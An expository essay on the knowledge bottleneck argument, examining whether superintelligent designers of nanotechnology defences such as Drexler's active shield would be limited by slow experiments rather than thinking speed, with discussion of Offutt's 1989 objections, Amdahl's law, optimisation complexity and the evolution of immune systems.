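# The knowledge bottleneck argument: whether superintelligent designers are limited by experiments rather than by thinking speed

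## Fast designers and the defences they were expected to build

The knowledge bottleneck argument is the claim that advanced design can move only as fast as designers gather empirical knowledge, so faster thinking alone brings limited gains. It concerns superintelligent designers, meaning AI systems that design technology much faster or much better than the best human engineers. People who accept the argument doubt the forecast, made by some, that such systems will produce mature technologies almost as soon as the systems exist. An engineer needs facts about materials, bodies, users and enemies as well as time to think, and some of those facts come only from experiments that are slow, expensive or too dangerous to run.

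The dispute developed in the late 1980s among people interested in nanotechnology, which for them meant building things atom by atom. Dan Offutt stated the objection in 1989 in response to a proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The book described a technology that might destroy life on Earth, a defence against it, and automated engineers fast enough to design the defence in time.

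### Assemblers, replicators and grey goo

Drexler started from the assembler, a molecular machine that follows a program to put reactive molecules in place one at a time, and so can build almost any stable structure. His evidence that such a machine is possible came from living cells, whose ribosomes already read instructions and build proteins. Because an assembler is itself a structure of atoms, it could build another assembler if it had the right program and supplies. That would make it a replicator, a machine that can copy itself from materials around it.

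Self-copying makes the technology both cheap and dangerous. Drexler asked readers to imagine a replicator in a bottle of chemicals that needs a thousand seconds to make one copy. In ten hours, thirty-six doublings would turn one machine into 2^36, or about 68 billion. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals did not run out long before. The frightening case is a replicator that can survive outside the bottle. Drexler pictured tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could out-compete real ones, spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem.

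Twenty years later, Drexler thought the public had badly misread the book. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) explains that the original book's assemblers were meant to depend on specially prepared materials, which would have made sensibly designed ones "useful but harmless". Further study had also persuaded him that tiny self-replicating machines are unnecessary, because a desktop-sized factory would be simpler and more efficient. Films and video games nevertheless continued to depict swarms of self-replicating machines.

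The correction removes a good part of the accident scenario. It does little to stop someone from building a dangerous replicator on purpose, which worries later writers more. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper from the Foresight Institute (a think tank that Drexler helped to found), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that even at the most advanced stage of nanotechnology, society should fear deliberate abuse more than biology-style accidents. Abuse is also harder to defend against, since an attacker can study the defence and build around it.

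### The active shield and its designers

Drexler proposed countering the replicators with an active shield, a deployed network of small machines that detects and destroys dangerous replicators. He likened these machines to white blood cells, and called the shield "active" to distinguish it from a fixed wall. A shield has to be present wherever a replicator might turn up, recognise machines that nobody has seen before, and destroy them faster than they copy themselves, without harming the living things around them. Drexler also wanted built-in constraints that would stop its owners from using it as a weapon.

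He expected human engineers to need help with this. His chapter on thinking machines describes automated engineering, in which computers take over more and more design work until a system can turn a broad specification into a detailed plan with little or no human help. Drexler separated this "technical AI" from "social AI", which would converse like a person, and thought the first could arrive without the second. One of his early examples was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that evolved fleets of ships for a war game and beat human players with them.

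Automated engineering was to work together with design-ahead, which means designing a technology in detail before the tools to build it exist. Known physics already determines much of how a molecular gear or bearing would behave, so engineers can design such parts, and whole systems of them, while assemblers are still years away. If fast automated engineers did this work, a stock of finished plans would be ready when the first working assembler was built. The builders of the shield would gain what Drexler called "a million-year lead in technology".

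The glossary of *Engines of Creation* defines engineering as the use of scientific knowledge and trial and error, so Drexler did not assume that thought alone would produce correct designs. In the chapter on dangers, he conceded that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the shields accurately, and based his confidence on the fact that living things have long defended themselves against invading replicators. He recommended design diversity, the use of differently designed components for the same purpose, so that a flaw in one need not bring down the whole system. He also proposed a way of testing shields.

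The tests would take place in sealed assembler laboratories, closed work spaces that let information in and out but let nothing else escape. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later popular book on nanotechnology, explains why this seemed practical. A cubic micron (a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side) has room for millions of components, so a few cubic microns would be enough for a large laboratory. To a device of that size, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person. A spark of static electricity is enough to incinerate the contents. Researchers could then run experiments without first getting a committee's approval.

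Drexler wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems to set threats and shields against each other inside such laboratories, in a long series of very small battles. The most promising shields would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

This is a serious programme of experiments, and it answers the crudest form of the objection, that Drexler forgot about testing. But thinking faster would not speed up all of these tests. A battle between molecular machines in a sealed speck may be over quickly. An Earthlike environment in space would be a huge construction project, and the soil, weather and organisms inside it would change at their usual speed however fast the designers thought. Even with a lead of a million years in design, they would have to wait for a trial lasting perhaps several seasons.

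Drexler welcomed a similar caution about the underlying technology. In his 2006 letter he praised a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, which had examined his technical work on error rates, speed and efficiency in molecular manufacturing. The committee found that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and asked for money for experimental demonstrations.

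### Where the factor of a million came from

The million-fold speed-up is a comparison of components. Its plainest statement is in Merkle (1989), in *Brain Computational Memory Limits*, a message that Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, wrote in an argument about the computing power of the brain. The moderator of sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group, reposted it there in June 1989. Merkle took the basic delay in a biological nervous system to be one millisecond and the basic delay in future computers to be under one nanosecond. Dividing the first by the second gives

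10⁻³ seconds ÷ 10⁻⁹ seconds = 10⁶,

so a machine that went through the same steps as a brain would finish them at least a million times sooner. Drexler had reached about the same figure in 1986 from the speed of signals, which travel along nerves at less than a hundred metres per second and through electronic circuits about a million times faster.

At that rate, a year of human thought takes about 32 seconds. Merkle added another factor of a million or more for parallel work, since a large enough machine could solve many instances of a problem at once. A designer with both advantages would be like a million engineers, each thinking a million times faster than usual.

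Merkle was replying to Thomas Donaldson, who had asked what such numbers mean when nobody has the software, or knows how to connect so many circuits into something that does what a brain does. Merkle granted both points and expected people to solve both problems. If all else failed, he thought, engineers could use instruments that image a brain with molecular precision to copy its parts and connect them in the original pattern, without understanding why the pattern works. The brain's existence, he argued, sets a lower bound on what a machine of equal complexity can do.

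Merkle's argument holds up well as a claim about computing, and it is compatible with the knowledge bottleneck argument. His millionfold speedup applies to the computing needed for problems that humans already solve. It would not make bacteria divide faster or a coating corrode sooner. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a one-day test would seem to last about 2,700 years.

### Why the defence had to come first

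If replicators double in number every thousand seconds, a defender who starts work after their release has hours, or at best days, to design a shield, manufacture it and spread it over the planet before there are too many replicators to stop. So the shield has to be in place before anyone can build such replicators, although both depend on the same breakthrough, the first working assembler. Drexler's solution was design-ahead. Most of the work on the shield could be done before the breakthrough, and a fast designer could finish the rest in the short interval after it.

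Peterson, Miller and Duettmann take up the same idea about three decades later. They expect that engineers will be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, which would leave time for safety work. Their shield is a network of watchers that also watch each other. It would be designed in the open, and all parties would switch it on at the same moment. But they doubt that anyone will use the time well. One side might be ready to deploy before its rivals and strike first, and even parties who want no war might attack because they fear that someone else is about to. They see "no simple answer" to this.

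Their pessimism is political. They worry about who will hold the designs and what the holders will do, and they more or less assume that simulation can yield a shield "that could actually defend against a nanotech attack". The knowledge bottleneck argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption. If a shield needs long testing under real conditions, that testing cannot be done in the window, because there is nothing to test until somebody can build it. Slow testing would also delay an attacker, but the attacker needs only one design that works somewhere, while the shield has to cope with every design that anyone might send against it.

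### Speed, quality of reasoning and knowledge

People discussing superintelligent designers often conflate three advantages. *Thinking faster* means going through the same steps of reasoning in less time. *Thinking better* means drawing conclusions that another reasoner would miss from the same information, including which question to ask next. *Knowing more about the world* means having facts that no amount of reasoning from existing information would establish.

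A baker has just moved into a flat with an old oven that burns bread in one corner, but does not know which corner. A baker who thinks a million times faster could read every book on ovens within minutes, but each loaf would still need forty minutes, so testing the corners one at a time would still take up to two hours and forty minutes. A baker who thinks better would spread small rolls over a single tray and find the hot corner in one bake. A neighbour who used to live in the flat can tell the baker that it is the back left corner without being quick or clever, because she burned many loaves there over the years.

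The fact that experiments take time doesn't settle the argument, because better reasoning can reduce how many are needed. In the example of the tray of rolls, good reasoning cut four bakes to one, and a still better reasoner might have found the corner from the scorch marks on the oven wall, without baking anything. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case for superintelligence. It compares two ways that human engineers work. Programmers can change software easily, so they release something that half works and then repair whatever breaks. A space probe is so expensive that its builders think for a long time beforehand, pack in as many experiments as they can, and fit general-purpose instruments that they can put to new uses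 from the ground. The page argues that a superhuman reasoner would treat the whole world as we treat space probes, and would be far better at it.

The comparison does show that the number of experiments engineers run depends partly on what the experiments cost, and so overstates how many the task strictly requires. It doesn't show how low the number can go. Space probes also rely on physics that earlier generations established through a great many experiments, and their builders test the hardware hard before launch. A shield against unknown replicators, which must work among living things and against an intelligent opponent, has much less prior experiment and testing to rely on. How much of what a superintelligent designer needs to know can come from faster and better thinking, and how much must come from experiments that run only as fast as the physical processes they test?

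## The 1989 argument that testing limits even the fastest designers

Dan Offutt, who worked at Philips Laboratories in New York State, made his objection in two short posts to sci.nanotech. He sent *Intractability of active-shield testing* (Offutt, 1989) on 21 June and *Swamping AI-based design with computational complexity* (Offutt, 1989) nine days later. He accepted that AI systems might one day think a million times faster than engineers, supposed that they would also be cheap and numerous, and asked how much sooner new technology would arrive.

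In his earlier June post, he expected progress to speed up, but by much less than a factor of a million. By the end of the month, he had concluded that no AI system would ever design a working active shield. The earlier post is more careful, though the later one makes a point about missing knowledge that is sounder than its mathematics.

### Faults that only use reveals

Offutt took the car as his example. Drivers take a new model through the roads, weather and collisions that it has to cope with, and for years their complaints, repair bills and accidents tell the designers how it performs. If a car lasts ten years, some facts about it come out only in the tenth. A designer who thinks faster gets none of this any earlier. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

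1. A design succeeds only if it suits the environment in which people will use it, and almost any feature of that environment can make it fail.
2. Designers never have complete information about the environment, and neither do the people who write simulations or build mock-ups of it.
3. Some flaws therefore come to light only in real use.
4. Designers need what they learn from real use in order to improve the next design.
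5. Real use takes its own time, and nobody can hurry it without substantial risk.
6. So designers who think a million times faster will not produce in one year what ordinary designers would produce in a million years.

The third step is stronger than the first two justify. Offutt called such flaws "in-principle-unpredictable", but incomplete information does not always lead to a hidden flaw, because much of what a designer doesn't know makes no difference. A bridge builder, for example, doesn't need to know who will drive across. But designers usually cannot tell in advance which gaps in their knowledge matter, and this weaker claim is enough to support the conclusion wherever failure would have serious consequences.

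Offutt thought the problem would be worse for nanomachines. They would probably be more complex for their size than existing machines, and the more complex a machine is, the harder it is to predict how it will behave in its surroundings.

### Three bad ways to test a shield

The active shield is the hardest case, because its builders have no good place to test it. Offutt argued that without real-world tests, they will miss many or most of its flaws. But if they test it in the real world against the replicators it is meant to stop, the disaster has already begun. They could use a small sealed ecosystem, such as a closed greenhouse, but the shield could then fail because of something the greenhouse lacked. He thought simulations were even less satisfactory.

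The greenhouse objection applies directly to Drexler's plan to use sealed laboratories first and then run trials in Earthlike environments in space. Others in the newsgroup shared this worry. In *free and lab nanotechnology*, Bagwill (1991) stressed the big difference between nanomachines in a laboratory, which people assume they can control, and nanomachines loose in the world.

Still, engineers learn a great deal from wind tunnels and crash dummies, even though every test bed lacks something. The objection shows that a shield that passed in the greenhouse might fail outside, but not that it probably would. The likelihood of failure depends on how many of the missing features matter, and a larger and more varied greenhouse would leave out fewer of them.

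Offutt also overlooked a fourth option. Builders could release the shield in the open and test it on decoys, machines that resemble replicators but cannot copy themselves without a chemical not found in nature. These tests would show whether the shield survives frost and whether it attacks bees, but not how well it works against a freely multiplying replicator designed to evade it.

### Offutt's own caveats

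Offutt ended his first post with caveats, several of which weaken his case. Some kinds of feedback arrive earlier than others, so the delay depends partly on what designers choose to look for. Designers can also vary how much effort they put into studying the environment beforehand. He left open how much small errors in their understanding of it would matter, though he suspected that apparently trivial details can have large effects given enough time.

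Another caveat is that a design partly determines the conditions it will meet. Sports cars, for example, have more accidents than family saloons partly because people use them differently. The problem is worse for a shield, because attackers would build new replicators to get around it, and tests against earlier ones might then be a poor guide to its performance.

Offutt argued that a complex machine can fail even in simple surroundings, because its parts can affect one another in ways its designers do not foresee. The example was Apollo 13, the Moon mission that an onboard explosion cut short in 1970, even though empty space is a very simple environment. But the example does not clearly favour testing over thought. NASA's investigators traced the explosion to an oxygen tank whose heater switches were made for 28 volts but had received 65 volts on the ground. Both figures were on record before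 launch. A very fast designer could have read all the specifications and might have noticed the mismatch without running any tests.

### Two arguments against ever designing a shield

The post of 30 June contains two arguments that Offutt ran together. One is about computation:

1. Some problems are easy to state but would take even an enormous number of computers far longer than a trillion years to solve. An example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, when the list has a million cities chosen at random.
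2. Designing an active shield is clearly much more complex than problems of this kind.
3. So no speed-up that anyone could achieve would be enough to design one.

The other is about knowledge:

1. Designers can shorten a search if they know enough to tell which possibilities are worth trying.
2. To design a shield that protects people, they would need to know how replicators and the human body interact, and nobody knows this.
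3. To find out, researchers would have to infect people with harmful replicators and watch the effects, over many years.
4. Such experiments are out of the question.
5. So the designers will never have the knowledge they need.

The third premise of the knowledge argument involves a "forbidden experiment", this debate's term for a test that would supply the missing knowledge but is too dangerous or unethical to run. Offutt supported the premise with a comparison to the evolution of immune systems.

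He presented the second argument as closing off an escape from the first, because the search is too large to do blindly and the knowledge that would guide it is missing. But either argument could hold without the other. For example, four towns allow only three different round trips, which a child could compare if the distances between the towns were known. With a million towns and a complete table of distances, no knowledge is missing, but finding the very shortest trip may still be hopeless. A breakthrough in computing would solve the search problem but would not supply missing knowledge.

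Both arguments have a weak premise. The computational argument assumes that more complex problems are harder to solve, but people plan weddings every week, and a wedding involves far more considerations than a list of cities. The knowledge argument depends on how long the experiments would take, which Offutt put at "many (tens? billions?) years". Tens of years would be a long research programme, while billions would rule the shield out, and the only reason he gave for preferring the larger figure was the comparison with evolution. He also didn't ask how much researchers could learn from animals or from human tissue in a dish, although his objection to the greenhouse would apply to those as well.

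He concluded that people should pay more attention to static barriers, sterilisation and other defences that designers might actually be able to produce. He did not describe any, but it is easy to see why his arguments would not rule them out. A thick wall can block a replicator without any means of identifying it. Enough heat will destroy any machine made of molecules, whoever designed it, and engineers understand heat well. These methods suit a laboratory or a small outbreak. They are much less useful once replicators have spread through forests and soil, because sterilising the biosphere would destroy what people are trying to save.

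### An adequate shield and the best possible shield

The newsgroup's moderator, J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University, added a reply in brackets beneath Offutt's post, signed "JoSH". Hall later proposed, in *Utility Fog*, a material made of robots the size of a human cell. He agreed that finding the optimal shield is surely intractable, but pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to chess and to compilers that rewrite programs to make them run faster. Plenty of machines play chess acceptably even though nobody can play it perfectly. In his view, designing active shields was like the rest of life, with "no absolute guarantees of success". The thread seems to have ended there.

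Offutt's example makes it possible to check Hall's point. The obvious method for the travelling salesman problem is to measure every tour and keep the shortest. From a fixed starting city there are (n − 1)! tours through n cities, where (n − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. According to the Dutch operations research society VVSOR (2020), a computer that checks a million tours a second needs 0.12 milliseconds for six cities, just over a day for fifteen, and 8.3 × 10¹⁹ centuries for thirty-three.

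A million-fold speed-up barely helps with this method. The faster computer could handle nineteen cities in under two hours, but twenty would take it about 34 hours. In a day, it could therefore handle nineteen cities, compared with fourteen for the slower computer. For a million cities, the number of tours has more than five and a half million digits. Offutt imagined 10^100,000 supercomputers working in parallel, but dividing the tours among them would shorten that number by only 100,000 digits. He would be right if designers had to search this way.

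Mathematicians start with a reasonable tour and keep making changes that shorten it. To find out how good the result is, they use the method that the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* describes. They write down an easier problem whose permitted solutions include every tour and also some things that are not tours. The best solution to the easier problem can never be longer than the shortest tour, so its length is a lower limit. If a known tour is only slightly longer than this limit, it must be close to the shortest, even though nobody knows the shortest one.

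The results are very close to optimal. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* is the problem of finding the shortest tour of 1,904,711 places around the globe, nearly twice as many as Offutt had in mind. Yuichi Nagata found the best known tour in October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record, and at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible tour. The University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) reports a tour by Bill Cook and Keld Helsgaun that is at most 0.00074 per cent longer than the shortest possible. They compare this to driving from New York to Los Angeles with a guarantee of being within half a city block of the best route.

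Finding the shortest route takes much more computing than finding a good one, which illustrates Hall's distinction between adequate and optimal. The University of Waterloo reports that Cook, Helsgaun and others used 250 years of computer time to prove they had found the shortest possible walk past 49,687 British pubs. The shortest tour of the 1.9 million places is still unknown.

Places on a globe are a convenient case, however, because a detour through a third town never shortens a journey. With an arbitrary table of distances, even guaranteeing a roughly good tour is as hard in the worst case as finding the best one. But Offutt asked for a randomly chosen problem, not the worst one.

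The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* generalises Hall's reply. The theorems that make problems look hopeless usually concern exact answers in the worst case. People with a practical task can accept an approximate answer, rely on typical cases being easier, or change the task. A robot that navigates a warehouse poorly, for example, does well once somebody paints lines on the floor. Offutt's static barriers also change the task, from recognising every replicator to keeping everything out.

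In *A Proof of the Complexity of Design*, Maimon and Braha (1992) proved that a simple version of the step in which a designer turns specifications into a solution is computationally intractable. Like Hall, they concluded that designers should look for heuristics, which are methods that usually work but aren't guaranteed to.

The computational argument still found supporters. Naam (2002), in *design complexity of assemblers*, doubted that the whole planet would have enough computing power by 2050 to design an assembler. But if design is that hard, the threat becomes less likely along with the defence. Brown (1998), in *RE: Challenge of Design Complexity*, thought that the same complexity made grey goo unlikely, because somebody would have to design a machine able to out-compete living things. Offutt expected dangerous replicators "inevitably" to get loose, so he needed a reason why they would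 be so much easier to design than shields. One such reason is that an attacker needs only one design that works, but that reason does not depend on the travelling salesman problem.

### What Hall's reply leaves standing

Hall answered the argument about computation, but his examples do little to answer the argument about knowledge, because computing power is the only thing missing in each of them. A mathematician with a table of distances can add up the length of any tour and see whether a change has improved it. A compiler writer can run the program and time it. A designer who does not know what replicators do inside a body lacks the data for such a check and, even with unlimited computing power, could not tell an adequate shield from a useless one.

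Settling for less than the optimum reduces the need for knowledge in many fields. An engineer who is unsure how strong the steel is can make the beam twice as thick. A shield designer has no obviously safe way to err, because a shield that attacks suspicious objects more readily will miss fewer replicators but also attack more of the body's own cells. To find a setting that keeps both kinds of harm tolerable, the designer needs some of the facts Offutt said were missing.

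A "good enough" defence also has to be closer to perfect when the threat multiplies. A salesman whose tour is 0.05 per cent too long wastes 0.05 per cent of the petrol, but if 0.05 per cent of a population of replicators can evade a shield, the survivors can restore the original number in eleven doublings. At Drexler's rate of one doubling every thousand seconds, that takes about three hours.

The knowledge argument withstands Hall's reply only if neither permitted experiments nor calculations from known facts could give designers enough information for an adequate shield. Offutt asserted this but did not show it.

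### Thinking time, testing time and Amdahl's law

The argument of the first post is easier to examine as a formula, although Offutt did not write one:

T = D/s + R × t

Here T is the total time a project takes, D is the time human designers would spend thinking, and s is the factor by which the new designers think faster. R is the number of test rounds that must run in sequence, and t is the time each round takes. A test round is one cycle of building or trying something, waiting for the result and using it to choose the next step. Tests that run side by side count as one round.

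Suppose a project needs eight years of thinking and four test rounds of six months each. Human designers would finish in 8 + 4 × 0.5 = 10 years. For designers who think a million times faster, the thinking would take about four minutes, but the tests would still take two years, so the project would finish only five times faster.

Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program which has to run one step at a time limits the gain from adding processors. If p is the share of the original time that a speed-up affects, then

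overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In the example p is 0.8. As s grows without limit, p/s disappears and the overall speed-up approaches 1/0.2, which is 5.

By this argument, designers could make a million years of progress in one year only if their projects needed almost no testing. Testing that took one millionth of the original time, or about five minutes of a ten-year project, would cut the speedup from a million to 500,000.

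People on sci.nanotech disagreed about the size of the speed-up, but a factor of a few dozen already gives nearly all the benefit of faster thinking. Hall had forecast that computers would improve by a factor of a thousand to a million within ten to twenty years. Bates (1989), in *Re: Dangers of Nanotech*, thought about thirty per decade was more accurate. With a speed-up of thirty, the eight years of thinking become a little over three months, and the project takes about 2.3 years, compared with two if thinking took no time.

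The formula overstates the time a fast designer needs because it treats R and t as fixed, when designers can choose how to divide a problem between thought and tests. Human designers make that choice knowing that thought is slow and expensive. A designer with a million-fold speed-up could do eight thousand years of thinking in about three days. If that thinking made a single six-month round unnecessary, it would save almost six months. The two years in the example are therefore what a fast designer would need if it kept to human working habits, which a sensible one would change.

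That leaves three ways to shorten the part of the work that fast thought does not speed up directly:

- Designers can get by with fewer rounds, by choosing better experiments and learning more from each.
- They can replace some rounds with calculation, which moves work from the slow term of the formula to the fast one.
- They can make each round shorter, for instance by measuring an early sign of failure instead of waiting for the failure itself.

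Offutt allowed that designers can study the environment beforehand, build models of it and choose which kinds of feedback to seek, but he doubted that these methods would be enough. How much they help depends on the technology. If they fall short for a car, the worst outcome is a long wait.

The formula does not cover forbidden experiments, because a round that nobody may run has no length. Designers can then only calculate the answer or find a permitted experiment that bears on the same question. If they can do neither, R × t has no finite value and extra speed does not help.

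## What the evolution of immune systems does and does not show

Offutt's comparison with evolution is two bracketed sentences long. Offutt wrote that natural evolution effectively had to run the infections that are forbidden to researchers in order to develop existing immune systems, and that this "took billions of years."

He was right about the method, because genes that resist a disease can spread only if the disease kills some animals or leaves them with fewer young than their neighbours. He was only partly right about the time. The doubtful step is his unstated assumption that designers would need anything like the same series of infections.

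### How old immune systems are

Only the oldest immune defences have had billions of years to evolve. Life has existed for at least 3.5 billion years, and viruses probably for most of that time. Bacteria resist viruses in several ways. Some make enzymes that cut up foreign DNA. Others keep short pieces of DNA from viruses that attacked their ancestors and use them to recognise the same virus again. Plants and insects inherit receptors for substances that many microbes share, such as parts of bacterial cell walls.

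Offutt presumably had in mind the adaptive immune system, which can produce an antibody against a germ that none of the animal's ancestors encountered. This system is much younger: jawed vertebrates have had it for roughly 500 million years, and its main parts seem to have come together within some tens of millions of years. Jawless lampreys have a system that works in much the same way but builds its receptors from a different family of proteins, so this way of detecting germs probably evolved twice.

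Offutt could fairly reply that the younger system used cells, proteins and signals that had taken the previous three billion years to evolve. But designers do not have to evolve those again, because they can take them from any mouse.

### How fast selection gathers information

Biologists have tried to measure how much information a population can gain through natural selection in a generation. They count in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives an example. If every couple has sixteen children and the population stays the same size, only two of the sixteen breed. This cuts the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits, but the actual gain is lower because luck decides many deaths. Yudkowsky estimated that mammals gain about one bit per generation, shared among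 all the genes under selection in the whole population.

*No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that no fixed ceiling exists because some species have enormous numbers of offspring, but the ceiling rises only with the logarithm of that number. A fish that lays a million eggs, of which two survive to breed, has a ceiling of about nineteen bits.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had made a similar estimate decades earlier, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He tied the rate at which genetic information accumulates to the fitness that a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His value for that loss, 0.199, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals might have gained some 10⁸ bits, or about twelve megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. In 1995 R.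 P. Worden also derived a low limit, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism.

In a model by the physicist David MacKay, a population that relied on mutation alone gained at most about one bit per generation. With sexual recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes, it could gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. For a genome of a hundred million units, that is around ten thousand bits. One descendant can inherit useful variants that arose in different individuals, so selection can work on many genes at once. But MacKay assumed that each gene adds its own fixed amount to fitness. Many real genes help only in combination with others, so his figure is probably too high.

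Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They defined a cost of selection, C, which is larger the more unequally the members of a population can expect to reproduce. The information gained in one generation cannot exceed

k × N × C

bits, where N is the size of the population and k is 1 for offspring with one parent and 2 for offspring with two, if selection acts on both. The early work had in effect put the limit at C alone.

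Their example has a population of 10,000, two parents and a cost of 0.03, so the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that is 600 million bits, a tenth of the most that the human genome could hold. Under the older limit, the same population would gain 0.03 bits per generation, or 30,000 bits (less than four kilobytes) over a million generations.

A population can approach the higher rate only if selection acts weakly on each of a great many genes. Strong selection makes a gene spread faster, but most of that selection then affects the speed of the spread rather than the outcome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that our ancestors came near 600 bits, since some of the selection on them was probably strong and some may have reversed earlier gains.

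A single beneficial mutation spreads slowly under any of these limits. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, a chapter on when people can hope to improve on evolved bodies, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) give figures for a mutation that starts in 0.01 per cent of a population. If it raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, it takes 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years in humans. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years.

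The limits in the worked example differ by a factor of 20,000, so it would be risky to rely much on the exact rate. Yudkowsky relied on one to calculate that the human genome can hold at most 25 megabytes of information, but according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, computer simulations contradicted his result. Still, even 600 bits per generation is only 75 bytes, about the length of a short sentence.

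### Trials used and trials needed

Slow learning by selection supports Offutt's argument less than it seems to. Suppose someone opens a lock with three dials by trying the numbers in order, and succeeds on the 731st attempt. We then know that 731 attempts were enough, but not that anyone needs so many. A thief who can feel each dial click separately needs at most thirty.

The evolution of immune systems shows that a certain number of infections was enough for a search without foresight. To establish that this number was the minimum, we would need a separate argument that no other search could succeed with fewer, and there are good reasons to think one could. Mutations don't become more likely because they would help, and selection uses little of the information available from each infection. When a fever kills a deer, the only effect on selection is that the deer has no more fawns. A vet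 who opens the carcass can see which organ failed, grow the germ from the blood and try twenty drugs on it.

An engineer can also make changes that selection cannot, because selection is blocked when the intermediate steps lower fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg use the appendix as an example. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery the infection often killed, so losing the organ would probably have raised fitness. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection may block every small step towards having none, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once. An engineer, they write, "can think backwards" from the goal to the changes that would reach it.

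Even a search without foresight goes faster when it can reuse parts that work. *Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (Potter, 2026) describes a simulation by the economist Brian Arthur that started from one simple logic gate and combined whatever had proved useful so far. It produced circuits as complex as a four-bit adder.

Still, the evolutionary record does not set a safe upper limit for a shield. Evolution tested immune systems on whole populations, in the real environment and without ethical constraints. Immune systems also had to meet a lower standard, since a species can lose half its members to a new disease and recover. An active shield would have to meet a higher one because it has only one biosphere to protect.

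### A search that starts after the infection

The adaptive immune system gets around the slowness of selection on genes. Its B cells make antibodies, and its T cells kill infected cells and direct other immune cells. Each cell carries only one kind of receptor. To build a receptor gene, a developing human B cell joins one piece of DNA from each of several sets, which allows nearly two million combinations. It also adds and removes DNA letters at random where the pieces join, which brings the number of possible receptors into the trillions. This happens before any infection, without information about which germs are coming.

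When a germ arrives, a few cells happen to have receptors that fit it, and those cells multiply. The B cells among them then mutate their receptor genes about a million times faster than normal. They compete to bind pieces of the germ, and those that bind best go on dividing. Within weeks, the antibodies bind far more tightly than the first ones did. Some of the successful cells survive for years, so the body is prepared if the germ returns.

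In terms of the testing argument, the body tests a great many variants at once, over many rounds, against the actual threat. Nobody has to design the experiment or get permission for it, because the infection has already happened. In 2020 most people who caught the new coronavirus recovered, although their genes contained no description of it.

This answers one version of Offutt's argument about knowledge. He wrote as though a designer would have to know in advance how replicators and the body interact. But a designer who could build a good enough learning system would need to know much less about each threat, and learning how such a system works might take far fewer experiments than finding a defence against every possible attacker. In *Principles of Security*, written for a strategy group of the US Navy, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2013) tried to use what evolution had produced in this way. Without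 having to repeat the infections that shaped the immune system, they took from it principles for protecting computer networks, such as spreading an improved detector through the whole system once one part has found it.

But the method takes time, so it depends on cruder defences. The first useful antibodies take about a week to appear. Bacteria in a rich broth can double every twenty minutes, nearly as fast as Drexler's imagined replicators, which would allow 504 doublings in that week. People survive because skin, fever, a shortage of iron and general-purpose immune cells keep the bacteria growing far more slowly. A shield that learned in the same way would need something to slow the replicators while it learned, so Offutt's static barriers would be part of the shield rather than an alternative to it.

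### Knowing what to leave alone

An immune system that can recognise anything can also recognise its own body, so it tests its own cells. Young T cells pass through the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone, whose cells display samples of proteins from all over the body. T cells that bind strongly to these samples mostly die, as do those that cannot bind at all, and only a few per cent survive.

The tests are imperfect. In type 1 diabetes, T cells destroy the cells that make insulin, and in multiple sclerosis they attack the insulation around nerves. Allergies are a milder error, in which the immune system reacts to harmless things such as pollen. Turning the whole system down would reduce these errors but let in more infections. The setting that evolved is a compromise, and it uses a lot of energy. Bostrom and Sandberg cite measurements in which the human metabolic rate rises by 13 per cent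 for each degree of fever.

The comparison supports Offutt most on this point. The body can test its detectors because the thymus can expose them to a fair sample of what they must not attack. The designers of a shield for the open world have no such sample. The shield would have to spare every beetle, fungus and soil bacterium, including the many species that biologists have never described, as well as whatever those species evolve into and any harmless machines people had made. Much of the knowledge in a natural immune system is about what not to attack in one kind of body, so it doesn't carry over to a forest.

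### When evolved complexity is a warning

Bostrom and Sandberg offer a way of judging how much respect evolution's work deserves. They wrote about drugs and genetic changes that might improve healthy people, and proposed that anyone with such an idea should first ask why we have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer:

- The trade-offs have changed. An immune system that saves energy made sense when food was scarce, and may be too thrifty for people with full refrigerators.
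- We want something different from what selection favoured. Contraception is useless for spreading genes and very useful to many people.
- Evolution could not get there. No animal has diamond teeth, because placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that cells get from the molecule that powers most of their chemistry.

If an idea has none of these answers, they expect it to fail or backfire. If nobody has any notion why the body is as it is, they advise great caution unless there is other evidence, such as long experience or animal tests. Even a good answer removes only one reason for suspicion, so they still want clinical trials. They point out that health authorities have promoted treatments based on large trials and later found the treatments harmful.

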